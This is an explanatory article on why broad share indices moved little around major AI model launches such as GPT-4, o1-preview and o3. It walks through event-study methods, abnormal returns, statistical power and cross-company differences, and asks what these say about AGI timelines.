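# Why share prices barely moved when AI models leapt ahead, and what that says about AGI timelines

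## How news about an AI model becomes a share-price change

Since OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web in November 2022, a handful of companies have competed to build more capable language models, programs that write text and code and answer questions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, by the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026), counts 30 dates between then and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, 16 of them in 2025. Some of these releases were capability jumps, meaning the new model clearly outperformed earlier ones.

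Three OpenAI models have become the standard cases: GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023; o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024; and o3, announced on 20 December 2024. AI researchers saw each as a leap. Broad share indices rose on all three days, but the gains are generally attributed to other news, such as inflation figures, bank shares and interest rates, and no separate reaction to the models stands out. Some people cite this as evidence that AGI is not close. They argue that if machines able to do most human work were only a few years away, each big step towards them should be worth a great deal of money to somebody, and investors should be bidding for the shares of whoever stands to collect it. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how news affects share prices.

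### What the three models could newly do

GPT-4 advanced mostly in breadth. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it got 86.4% right, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It also accepted images as input. It remained poor at competitive programming (below the 5th percentile on Codeforces), and OpenAI warned that it still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

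OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The models became more accurate the longer they worked on a problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports first-try scores of 9% for the older GPT-4o, 45% for o1-preview and 74% for the full o1, which was not yet being released, on the 2024 AIME, a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. In simulated Codeforces contests, the same three models reached the 11th, 62nd and 89th percentiles. The gains were uneven across tasks, with human raters preferring o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

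o3's striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that people find easy and that the researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can cope with unfamiliar tasks. Language models had made almost no progress on it, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". It put the cost at about $26 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the more expensive one, for work that it could pay a person about $5 to do. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

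### Why only surprises move a share price

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's future profits, which arrive mostly as dividends and share buybacks. Investors value a later payment less than an immediate one, so they mark it down by a yearly discount rate. At 5% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today; at 6% it is worth $56. The price of a share is the sum of all such marked-down payments:

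price = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment in the first year, E[ ] stands for what investors expect, and r is the discount rate. News can change the price by changing the expected payments or r. An observer cannot tell from the share price alone which of the two has changed, so Andrews and Farboodi studied government bonds, whose payments are fixed in advance.

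Under the efficient-market hypothesis, prices always "fully reflect" available information, as Fama (1970) put it in *Efficient Capital Markets*. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that this results from competition between traders, because anyone who sees a sign of higher future value that is not yet in the price will buy, pushing the price up until it is. Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis by the information they cover: past prices only (weak form), all public information (semi-strong form), or even what only insiders know (strong form). Model launches fall under the semi-strong form because published benchmark scores are public. Fama called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true, but he found no important evidence against it in tests using public information.

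If a share price already reflects what investors know, only the unexpected part of an announcement can move it. Suppose a company is worth $110 a share if its new model works and $100 if it does not, and investors put the chance of success at 80%. The share then trades at about $108 before the launch. A successful launch raises it to $110, a gain of 1.9%, even though the company is worth 10% more with a working model than without one. A failure would lower it to $100, a loss of 7.4%.

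Real data on company earnings show the same pattern. MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) compared 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index with analysts' forecasts. When profits beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, shares gained an average of 0.97% that day, after allowing for the market's movement. They lost an average of 0.68% when profits fell short by more than 2.5%. When profits were close to the forecast, the average move was indistinguishable from zero, however good or bad the profits themselves were. The shares with good news had also gained about 1.0% over the twenty trading days before the announcement.

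Nobody publishes a consensus forecast of this kind for AI models, so the size of the surprise has to be guessed. Andrews and Farboodi used estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, where volunteers predict when a general AI will arrive. In the weeks around their 30 release dates, the median estimate moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times. Other news in those weeks must have contributed, but the split suggests that a model can beat all its predecessors and still fall short of what people expected.

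### Abnormal returns

On most days much of a share's movement has nothing to do with the company. Event studies, the standard method for measuring how news affects prices, therefore work with the abnormal return: the share's return minus the return that one would expect from the market's movement over the same days. In the version that MacKinlay calls the market model,

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

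where R is the share's return and Rₘ the market's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and alpha (α) is its average return on days when the market stands still, which is normally close to zero. Researchers estimate both from a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. In the earnings study the stretch was 250 trading days.

Suppose a share rises 2% on the day of a launch while the market rises 1.5%. If its beta is 1.2 and its alpha is zero, it would be expected to rise 1.2 × 1.5% = 1.8% on an ordinary day with the same market gain, so its abnormal return is 0.2%. A headline would report the 2%, and a reader who subtracted only the market's gain would attribute 0.5% to the launch, more than twice the right figure.

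Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over an event window of several days, because news can leak early or arrive late. OpenAI announced o3 on a Friday, and *Fortune* published *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) at 3:44 p.m. New York time, sixteen minutes before the stock exchanges closed. Investors who read about it that evening could not trade on it in regular hours until Monday. A longer window includes their trades, but it also includes the effects of more unrelated news.

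If an AI advance makes nearly every company more valuable, subtracting the market's return removes that gain from the abnormal return. A broad index has no wider market to subtract, so the natural comparison is with the index's own average day. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same launch. *Muted*, meaning that an abnormal return is small or can't be distinguished from ordinary price movement, describes the broad indices better than the gaps between companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure in the few days around major model releases.

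### The parts of a reaction

Campbell (1991), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, showed that an unexpected share return must come from a change in expected dividends or a change in expected future returns, which is to say in discount rates. In monthly US data for 1927 to 1988 he attributed a third of the variation to each, and the last third to the two changing together. So discount rates are no minor correction. For a model launch it helps to split the dividend part once more and to set apart whatever else happened that day:

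reaction ≈ (surprise × value to shareholders) + discount-rate effect + noise

Surprise is the fraction of the advance that investors had not expected. Value to shareholders is the percentage that investors think the advance would add to the share price if they had expected none of it.

Some invented numbers show how a real advance can barely move a share price. Suppose a new model adds 3% to a company's value, but investors had already priced in 60% of that gain. The news then raises the share price by the remaining 40% of the gain, or 1.2%. Suppose the discount rate also rises by three basis points (0.03 percentage points). If a company's dividends grow at a constant rate forever, its share price is next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Widening that gap from 4 to 4.03 percentage points lowers the price by about 0.7%. If unrelated news takes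 off another 0.4%, the share ends the day up 0.1%.

A model's release surprises investors less when they already expect it. On the day o1-preview was released, the developer Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that rumours about it had circulated under the codename "strawberry". Outsiders also get to use some models early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. There was probably more room for surprise with o3, because Goldman recalled that the previous month had been full of talk that progress was slowing.

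The value to shareholders can be small even when the advance is large. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023 or 2024, so investors could trade on its models only through other companies, such as its partners, suppliers and rivals. A system that spends $26 on a puzzle that a person will solve for $5 would also have to become much cheaper to run before it could earn a profit on that work. And the value can be negative. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) treats news of better AI agents as making some business models more valuable and others more vulnerable. In an index that holds both kinds of company, the gains and losses at least partly offset each other.

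Changes in discount rates can offset the effect of higher expected profits on share prices. Investors who come to expect much faster economic growth have less reason to save, which tends to push up interest rates and lower the present value of future payments. Discount rates could also fall, which would enlarge the price reaction. Because these changes affect the whole market, they matter most for index moves and largely drop out of abnormal returns.

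Noise is everything else that moved the price. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and on the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude model. A true effect of a few tenths of a percent is hard to detect in such a week.

The reaction may also be small because investors' own estimate of what the news is worth is too low. They may not hear of a benchmark result, may not understand it, or may not believe that it will ever matter to profits. In that case the share is mispriced. Anticipation, profits that go elsewhere, offsetting interest rates and noise don't imply mispricing, because each can explain a small reaction even if investors understood the news perfectly.

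### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people disagree about exactly what qualifies. The Metaculus question behind Andrews and Farboodi's classification requires a single system that passes an adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), has general robotic abilities and does well on a set of knowledge tests. ARC Prize proposed a looser and perhaps harder criterion, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

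Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Andrews and Farboodi use the term for AI that has a large and lasting impact on living standards, whether by changing what people can consume or by endangering human survival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in a 2023 essay on interest rates, use it for AI that brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The distinction between AGI and transformative AI matters for interpreting share prices because investors' returns depend on AI's effects. An AGI that regulators kept in the laboratory might add little to anyone's dividends, while a narrower system that automated most office work could change profits across the economy.

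A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities for different years. Someone with short timelines thinks AGI will probably arrive within a few years. The shortest timeline that Chow and colleagues considered, for transformative AI, was zero to ten years.

Their essay also separates what investors believe from whether they are right. Long-term interest rates were low at the time, and the three authors inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years. Either the investors were right and timelines are long, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise. Muted share-price reactions can be read in the same two ways, but only after working out whether investors' beliefs about AGI changed, since a flat price may not mean that they stayed the same.

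Inferring the truth from investors' beliefs requires some version of the efficient-market hypothesis. The public-information tests that Fama reviewed covered events such as earnings reports and stock splits, which happen often enough for investors to learn from their mistakes. Investors have not yet had that kind of practice with the arrival of AGI.

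## What share prices did around GPT-4, o1, o3 and later models

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose on the day of all three standard launches. The Nasdaq composite, which is weighted more heavily toward technology companies, also rose each time. The table gives each index's move on launch day and its further move over the following days.

| Launch | S&P 500, that day | Nasdaq, that day | S&P 500, afterwards | Nasdaq, afterwards |
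|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | +1.7% | +2.1% | +1.3% | +2.5% |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | +0.7% | +1.0% | +2.7% | +3.5% |
| o3 announcement, 20 December 2024 | +1.1% | +1.0% | +0.7% | +0.8% |

For GPT-4 and o1-preview, "afterwards" covers the next ten trading days. For o3 it covers the four trading days of Christmas week.

GPT-4 came out during a banking panic, the day after bank shares plunged. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/14/2023* (2023) linked that day's recovery in share prices to a rebound in several bank stocks and to a report showing that inflation was high but no worse than expected. The Associated Press' report for 28 March described a market that was only then regaining some stability.

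US share prices rose on 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview launched, but the launch may not have been the reason. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 9/12/2024* (2024) credited Nvidia and other big technology companies with driving the market up. Technology shares had also led the market the day before, when the S&P 500 gained 1.1% and the Nasdaq 2.2%, both more than on launch day, according to the Associated Press' report for 11 September.

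The S&P 500's 2.7% rise over the following ten trading days also has another explanation. The index jumped 1.7% on 19 September 2024, which the Associated Press attributed to a large interest-rate cut by the Federal Reserve. It gained about 1.0% over the other nine days combined. By launch day, the Associated Press' closing figures show, the index had risen 17.3% since the start of the year, or about 0.09% per trading day. At that pace, it would have gained 0.8% in nine days.

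On the day of the o3 announcement, Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 12/20/2024* (2024) cited a mild inflation report, which reassured investors two days after the Federal Reserve had alarmed them about interest rates. Because OpenAI announced o3 on a Friday, the following week is a better test. The S&P 500 gained 1.8% from Monday to Thursday, then lost 1.1% on Friday, which left it up 0.7% for the week in the Associated Press' figures. The Associated Press' report for 27 December 2024 said Nvidia, Tesla and Microsoft led Friday's fall. Nvidia lost 2% that day (NECN, 2024).

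None of the agency's three launch-day reports mentions OpenAI. But journalists' explanations of a day's trading are partly guesswork, so comparing technology shares with the rest of the market is a better check. The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by about half a percentage point on the day of GPT-4 and by a quarter of a point on the day of o1-preview, and it fell slightly behind on the day of o3. Gaps of that size are common because the Nasdaq usually moves more than the S&P 500. It finished 1.1 points ahead on the day before o1-preview and 0.8 points ahead on the day after the rate cut.

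The strongest evidence of a reaction is the Nasdaq's 1.2-point lead in the ten trading days after GPT-4's release. Investors were also trying to work out which banks were sound during those two weeks, which may explain more of the lead than GPT-4 does.

### Thirty releases compared with random dates

Three days are too few to separate a reaction from coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi instead averaged over their 30 release dates. They mainly studied government bonds, but they ran the same analysis on the S&P 500 and Nvidia. They chose the four labs whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They added Nvidia because several of the labs use its chips, so its future sales should respond to AI news from any lab.

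Their list includes GPT-4 and o1-preview but not the o3 announcement of 20 December 2024. Instead, it includes the release of OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model on 31 January 2025. The December announcement falls inside the event window for o3-mini, about 26 trading days before the release, so any jump in share prices that o3 caused would count as movement several weeks before a launch. The list also includes lesser updates, such as Claude 2.1 and GPT-5.1, which would lower the average reaction if investors respond only to large advances.

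The event window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, roughly six weeks on either side. Thirty windows of 61 days make 1,830 days, while the 38 months of the sample contain only about 800 trading days. The average day therefore belongs to more than two windows at once. To avoid crediting the whole of a day's movement to each of several releases, Andrews and Farboodi estimated this equation:

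Δpₜ = Σ_τ Σ_j αⱼ · 1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Here Δpₜ is the price change on day t, τ runs over the release dates, j runs from −30 to 30, and εₜ is the part of the change that the releases don't explain. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals one if day t is j trading days from release τ, and zero otherwise. A day three trading days after one release and ten before another is assigned α₃ + α₋₁₀. Adding up the α's from j = −30 onwards gives the price's typical path through the window. The equation assumes that every release has the same effect at the same distance and that overlapping effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi call this an imperfect solution, but prefer it to ignoring the overlap.

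They then estimated one path for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasts of general AI's arrival moved earlier, and another for the 13 around which the forecasts moved later. The forecast change covers 15 trading days on either side of each release. If investors treat faster AI progress as good news for profits, and nothing offsets it, the first path should rise above the second.

A rising path alone would prove little, because share prices rose during most of this period. At its 2024 pace, the S&P 500 gained more than 5% in an ordinary stretch of 61 trading days. To see what the same calculation shows when nothing special happens, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates and repeated the estimate for each. Every set had the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real list, so the 16 releases of 2025 were compared with other days in 2025. A real path counts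 as unusual if it is more extreme than nearly all of the placebo paths.

For both the S&P 500 and Nvidia, the two paths mostly stay close to their placebo averages, except for short periods early in the window, well before the release. So even around releases that brought the forecast date of AGI closer, both moved roughly as they did around random dates.

The test could miss a quick reaction, because a 1% jump on launch day is small compared with two months of ordinary price movement. Andrews and Farboodi present the share results only as initial evidence. But investors do seem to have learned something from the releases, because long-term bond yields fell around the same dates.

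An average near the placebo line could also come from two opposite reactions cancelling out. All the models on their list are closed, meaning the lab doesn't release the weights (the numbers that training produces). An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might hurt the companies that sell access to closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones from late 2022 to 2025, using 15 trading days on either side of each release.

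In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around releases of open models than around releases of closed ones. Over the whole period, the S&P 500 did about the same around both, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open models. Many of these differences are statistically insignificant, and Björkegren concludes that whether technology shares respond differently to the two kinds of release can't be determined from the data. Andrews and Farboodi's sample had no open models, so offsetting reactions to open and closed releases can't explain their flat result.

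### Differences between companies

Reactions look much larger when researchers study selected companies. *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (Kodali and Gao, 2024), a student research project at George Mason University, measured the returns of 20 "leading AI-related companies" around three OpenAI launches. The returns were 3.94% for ChatGPT, 6.66% for GPT-4 and 4.55% for GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model from May 2024. The t-statistic for GPT-4 (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 5.98, and researchers conventionally treat values above about 2 as significant.

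These figures depend on which 20 companies the study used, and the published abstract gives neither their names nor a rule for choosing them. A list of leading AI companies drawn up in 2024 would probably favour companies whose shares had done well since 2022, because a rising share price helps make a company look like a leader. Nvidia's shares had gained 150% and Meta's 142% between ChatGPT's release and the publication of UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*. A share that gains 150% in a year rises by nearly 4% in an average ten trading days, so anyone who picks such shares afterwards will find gains around almost any date, not just around model launches.

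The Nasdaq rose 4.7% from the close before GPT-4's release to the close ten trading days after it. The abstract describes the 6.66% only as a return and gives no event window. If it is a raw return over a similar period, the general rise in technology shares accounts for most of it.

The high t-statistic doesn't remove these doubts. The share prices of 20 companies in related businesses tend to rise and fall together, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent measurements would. The study suggests that shares associated with AI rose around GPT-4, but 6.66% is a poor estimate of how much GPT-4 raised them.

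Researchers can avoid hindsight by ranking companies before each release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by the economists Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, does this with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The economists combined the weekly growth in text processed, money spent and active users into a single measure. For each listed American company, they estimated how strongly its share price had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for moves in the overall market.

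Before each release, they sorted the companies by exposure into five groups of about 680. They then calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed one, giving larger companies more weight. This return is the difference between the two groups' returns, so any gain that AI brings to all companies equally cancels out.

The main sample has 29 releases between April 2024 and March 2026 by the study's "frontier providers" (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI). A second sample has 36 releases by other companies. The table shows the average gap from the release day to five trading days later, with t-statistics in brackets.

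| Adjustment | Frontier releases | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Three factors | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The lower rows remove returns that the two groups would probably have earned anyway, given the kinds of company in them. The three-factor model adjusts for the market, company size and how cheap a share is relative to the company's assets. The five-factor model also adjusts for profitability and investment. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, and it matters here because the most exposed companies had already done better over the previous year.

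These adjustments remove about half of the gap around frontier releases. The remaining gap is positive in every row, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero under the three-factor and five-factor models. The final figure of 0.93% is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. With 29 events, the average can also shift noticeably because of one extreme case, such as DeepSeek's R1, which preceded a steep fall in Nvidia's shares.

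The three economists found that the most exposed companies also beat the least exposed in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% per week, or about 0.4% over six trading days. That leaves roughly 1.3 points of the unadjusted 1.73% gap attributable to the releases. The difference between the two columns also supports this reading, because releases by less advanced labs brought a smaller gap, and almost none after full adjustment.

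A company can rank as highly exposed here without being an AI company. In the S&P 500, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the highest exposure, and the travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy also rank high. The vaccine maker Moderna ranks lowest, and the chipmaker AMD is near the bottom. The average for the high-technology industry is close to zero. These rankings average each company's estimates over about two years. The sorting before each release uses only the latest 13 weeks of returns, so chance can put a single company in the wrong group, though such errors matter less in groups of 680 companies.

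This helps to reconcile the study with the flat result for Nvidia. If investors expect both winners and losers within the technology industry, those views won't show up in a single chipmaker's share price. The two studies also cover different events. The sample of 29 starts too late for GPT-4 and omits the December 2024 announcement of o3, but includes o1-preview and the full o3 release of April 2025.

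AI companies' share prices again moved in different directions after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared on Sunday 6 September 2026 that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. American exchanges were closed on Monday for Labor Day. On Tuesday CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15% and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2% (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Nvidia had also slipped 0.3% after Huang made a similar declaration in March.

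Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was responding to Astra in the shares of the companies that depend most on OpenAI. He thought the model had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year behind. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, but Luria said traders sell its shares to fund purchases of CoreWeave. On his account, the news was more about which lab is ahead than about how soon AGI will come.

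CoreWeave's 15% rise also exaggerates how far investors changed their minds, because the company carries heavy debts. As an invented example, a business worth $100 billion that owes $80 billion has $20 billion left for its shareholders. If good news makes the business worth 3% more, the debt stays the same and the shareholders' part grows to $23 billion, a rise of 15%. In general, the more a company owes, the more its shares swing. CoreWeave's shares had also been falling for months over worries about its debt, so some of the rise may have been a rebound. And all three moves are raw returns for a single day that followed a long weekend of other news.

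Even so, two companies that both depend on demand for AI computing finished the day 17 percentage points apart. An index hides most of that difference. Nvidia is worth many times as much as CoreWeave, so its 2% fall erased more market value than CoreWeave's 15% rise added. An index can also hide the gap in the release study. If the most exposed companies gain 0.85% and the least exposed lose 0.85%, the gap is 1.7%, but an index that weights both groups equally does not move.

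The broad indices therefore moved little, both on the three launch days and on average over 30 releases, and Nvidia's shares also moved little on average. The relative prices of different companies moved more, with a best estimate of a gap of about 1% around frontier releases after adjusting for risk. Investors seem to have revised their views about who gains from AI, even when they left their valuation of the whole market roughly unchanged.

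## How much of a reaction daily price noise can hide

When researchers report "no significant reaction" to a launch, they mean that the share price moved no more than it often does by chance. The launch may still have had an effect. If a share normally moves by 2% or 3% a day, a launch could add 2% to its price without the move looking unusual.

Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, distinguish two errors a test can make. A Type I error is finding a reaction when there was none, and a Type II error is missing a real one. Researchers choose the Type I error rate, usually 5%. The Type II error rate depends on how large the true reaction is, how noisy the price is and how many launches they study. If a test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real reaction, is only 15%, researchers will probably get a null result whether or not investors reacted.

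### The smallest effect a test can reliably find

Suppose a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. Averaging over N independent launches reduces the noise to a standard error of σ/√N. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the average as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would push half of all estimates below the line. For 80% of estimates to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Hence

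smallest reliably detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√N = 2.8 × σ/√N

The 80% power level is a convention, and MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* calls it typical. Jakiela's *Power Calculations* uses the same 2.8 for experiments that compare two groups of people, with an extra term for the share who receive the treatment.

*Using Daily Stock Returns* (Brown and Warner, 1985) found that the standard deviation of daily returns, σ, averaged 2.5% among American shares between 1962 and 1979. For 1990 to 2002, Kothari and Warner put σ at 1.4% in the least volatile tenth of companies and 11.8% in the most volatile tenth, with large companies generally less volatile than small ones. For a large technology share, 2.5% is a reasonable round number.

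If daily price noise is 2.5%, a single launch must move the share by 2.8 × 2.5% = 7% before a test can reliably find the effect. With three launches, the average effect must be 7%/√3, or about 4%, and with thirty, about 1.3%. The detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of launches, so researchers need four times as many launches to halve it.

Smaller effects usually go unnoticed. MacKinlay calculated that when an event adds 2% to a share's price and the daily noise is also 2%, the test detects the effect 17% of the time with one event and 41% with three. He concluded that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful.

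These amounts are huge in dollars. Nvidia's market value first passed $5 trillion in October 2025. At that value, 7% is $350 billion, or about eleven months of Nvidia's revenue at its mid-2026 rate of $96 billion a quarter. If investors decided that a new model had made Nvidia worth $200 billion more, a one-day test would probably still not detect the increase.

An estimate below 7% can still be statistically significant, as MDRC's title suggests. With one launch and noise of 2.5%, the threshold for significance is 1.96 × 2.5% = 4.9%. If the true effect is 2%, the estimate will exceed that threshold only about one time in eight, and only when noise has pushed it to more than double the true effect. Significant results from small samples therefore tend to overstate the true effect, which is another reason for caution about the large gains that some studies report for a few AI shares around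 a few launches.

A broad index is less noisy than a single share because its members' price moves partly cancel out. If the S&P 500 has a daily standard deviation of about 1%, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8% for one launch, 1.6% for three and 0.5% for thirty.

### Longer windows

A window of several days captures slower reactions but adds noise. If daily returns are independent, the standard deviation over L days is √L times the daily figure. The table shows the smallest average effect a test can reliably detect for a share with daily noise of 2.5%.

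| Window | One launch | Three launches | Thirty launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 days | 9.9% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 5 days | 15.7% | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| 11 days | 23.2% | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| 61 days | 54.7% | 31.6% | 10.0% |

Extending the window from one day to five multiplies the noise by 2.2. The longer window is still the better test if investors complete only a third of their reaction on the first day, because it then captures three times as much of the reaction. If they complete half on the first day, it captures only twice as much, and the one-day window is better.

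Brown and Warner used real share prices to test how much harder an effect is to detect over a longer window. They drew 250 samples of 50 shares, gave each share a random event date, and added an artificial 1% to its return. When they knew the day of the event, they detected the effect in 80% of samples. When the 1% could fall on any of eleven days and they had to test all eleven together, they detected it in 13%.

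Kothari and Warner give a more extreme comparison, for shares of average volatility. A test on a sample of six shares detects a 10% effect practically every time if the whole effect arrives on one known day. If the same effect is spread over six months, a test on 200 shares has only a 65% chance of detecting it.

MacKinlay recommends a two-day window when the timing of the news is uncertain by a day, because the longer window only modestly reduces the test's power. That suits o3, because some investors could not trade on Friday's announcement until Monday. A two-day window doesn't help with information that leaked weeks before a release.

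### Other news on the launch dates

The formula treats unrelated news as random noise that averages out. Three dates are too few to rely on that averaging, and each of the three standard launches coincided with other news that investors had good reason to trade on.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors, and regulators closed a second lender, Signature Bank, on Sunday. The S&P 500's 1.7% gain on Tuesday combines investors' reactions to GPT-4, the rebound in bank shares and the inflation report. If the banks and the inflation report raised the index by 1%, GPT-4 raised it by 0.7%. If they raised it by 2.5%, GPT-4 lowered it by 0.8%. The closing price isn't enough to tell which is right, and a longer window adds more unrelated news, since the next ten trading days included UBS's rescue of Credit Suisse and a rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

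The o1-preview launch fell between an inflation report and an interest-rate decision. The government published consumer prices on 11 September 2024 and producer prices on launch day. Investors were debating whether the Federal Reserve would cut its rate by a quarter or half a percentage point the following week. It cut by half a point on 18 September and share prices jumped the next day, so any window that runs five trading days past the launch includes that jump.

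On 18 December 2024, Federal Reserve officials signalled fewer rate cuts for 2025 than investors had expected, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%. The gain on Friday 20 December, the day o3 was announced, recovered part of that fall. That Friday was also a quarterly expiry date for options and futures, when trading is unusually heavy, and Congress was hours from a government funding deadline.

Subtracting the market's movement removes much of this noise from a single company's return, if the estimate of beta is good. Kothari and Warner point out that errors in beta hardly matter in short-window studies, because the market's expected return is only about 0.05% a day. Their argument works for an average over many ordinary days, but not for a single day like that of GPT-4's release, when the market rose 1.7%. Using a beta of 1.5 for a share whose true beta was 2 would add 0.85 percentage points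 to its abnormal return that day.

Turbulent weeks also increase σ. Kothari and Warner warn that prices often vary more around an event than before it, so a standard deviation from calmer months makes the test look more precise than it is. If the S&P 500's daily noise doubled to 2% during the banking panic, the smallest effect a test could reliably find on the day GPT-4 was released also doubled, to 5.6%.

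The usual remedy is to average over many releases so that unrelated good and bad news cancels out. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, which covered 15 releases, and gives the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as an example of the news they hoped to dilute. In the later version, which covers 30 dates, Andrews and Farboodi also adjusted their bond results for economic surprises, expected share-price volatility and the tone of economic news. These adjustments remove the effects of other news only to the extent that the measures capture it.

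### Sixteen releases in one year

More releases make a test more powerful only if each adds new information. Andrews and Farboodi use 61-day windows, and 2025 had 16 releases, so an average trading day that year falls in about four overlapping windows.

When two L-day windows share k days, their returns have a correlation of about k/L. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, so their 61-day windows share 60 days. Together, the two windows provide little more information than one.

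Overlapping windows also let a single shock count several times. The S&P 500 fell by more than 10% in the two trading days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. Those two days lie within 30 trading days of four releases on Andrews and Farboodi's list: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. In a simple average over releases, the tariffs would look like four bad reactions to AI.

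If the returns around different releases have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error of their mean is

σ/√N × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 releases, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the standard error, raising the detectable one-day effect for a single share from 1.3% to 2.5%. One-day windows rarely overlap, so their correlation should be small. The problem is severe for two-month windows, because only about 13 fit without overlapping into the roughly 800 trading days that Andrews and Farboodi studied, however many models the labs released. With 13 independent windows, an average effect would have to be about 6% on the S&P 500, or 15% on a share with daily noise of 2.5%, to be reliably detectable. The flat paths for the S&P 500 and Nvidia are therefore weak evidence against a reaction of a few percent.

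The same problem arises when researchers study many companies on one date. Brown and Warner tested samples of 50 shares with the same event day, treating the shares as independent and not subtracting the market's return. The test reported an effect in 25% of samples that had none, five times the intended rate. Subtracting the market's return reduced false alarms to 8%. But Brown and Warner picked their shares at random, whereas AI companies' shares also move together on industry news, and subtracting the market's return doesn't remove that movement. Kothari and Warner describe a safer method, in which researchers combine the companies into one portfolio and compare its return on the event day with its own daily ups and downs.

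Placebo dates partly address the overlap problem. Each placebo set is as concentrated in 2025 as the real dates, so the spread of the placebo results reflects the overlap as well as the occasional crash. The comparison assumes that releases are timed effectively at random within a year. That assumption fails if a lab rushes out a model in response to a rival's release, because real releases then cluster more than placebo dates do.

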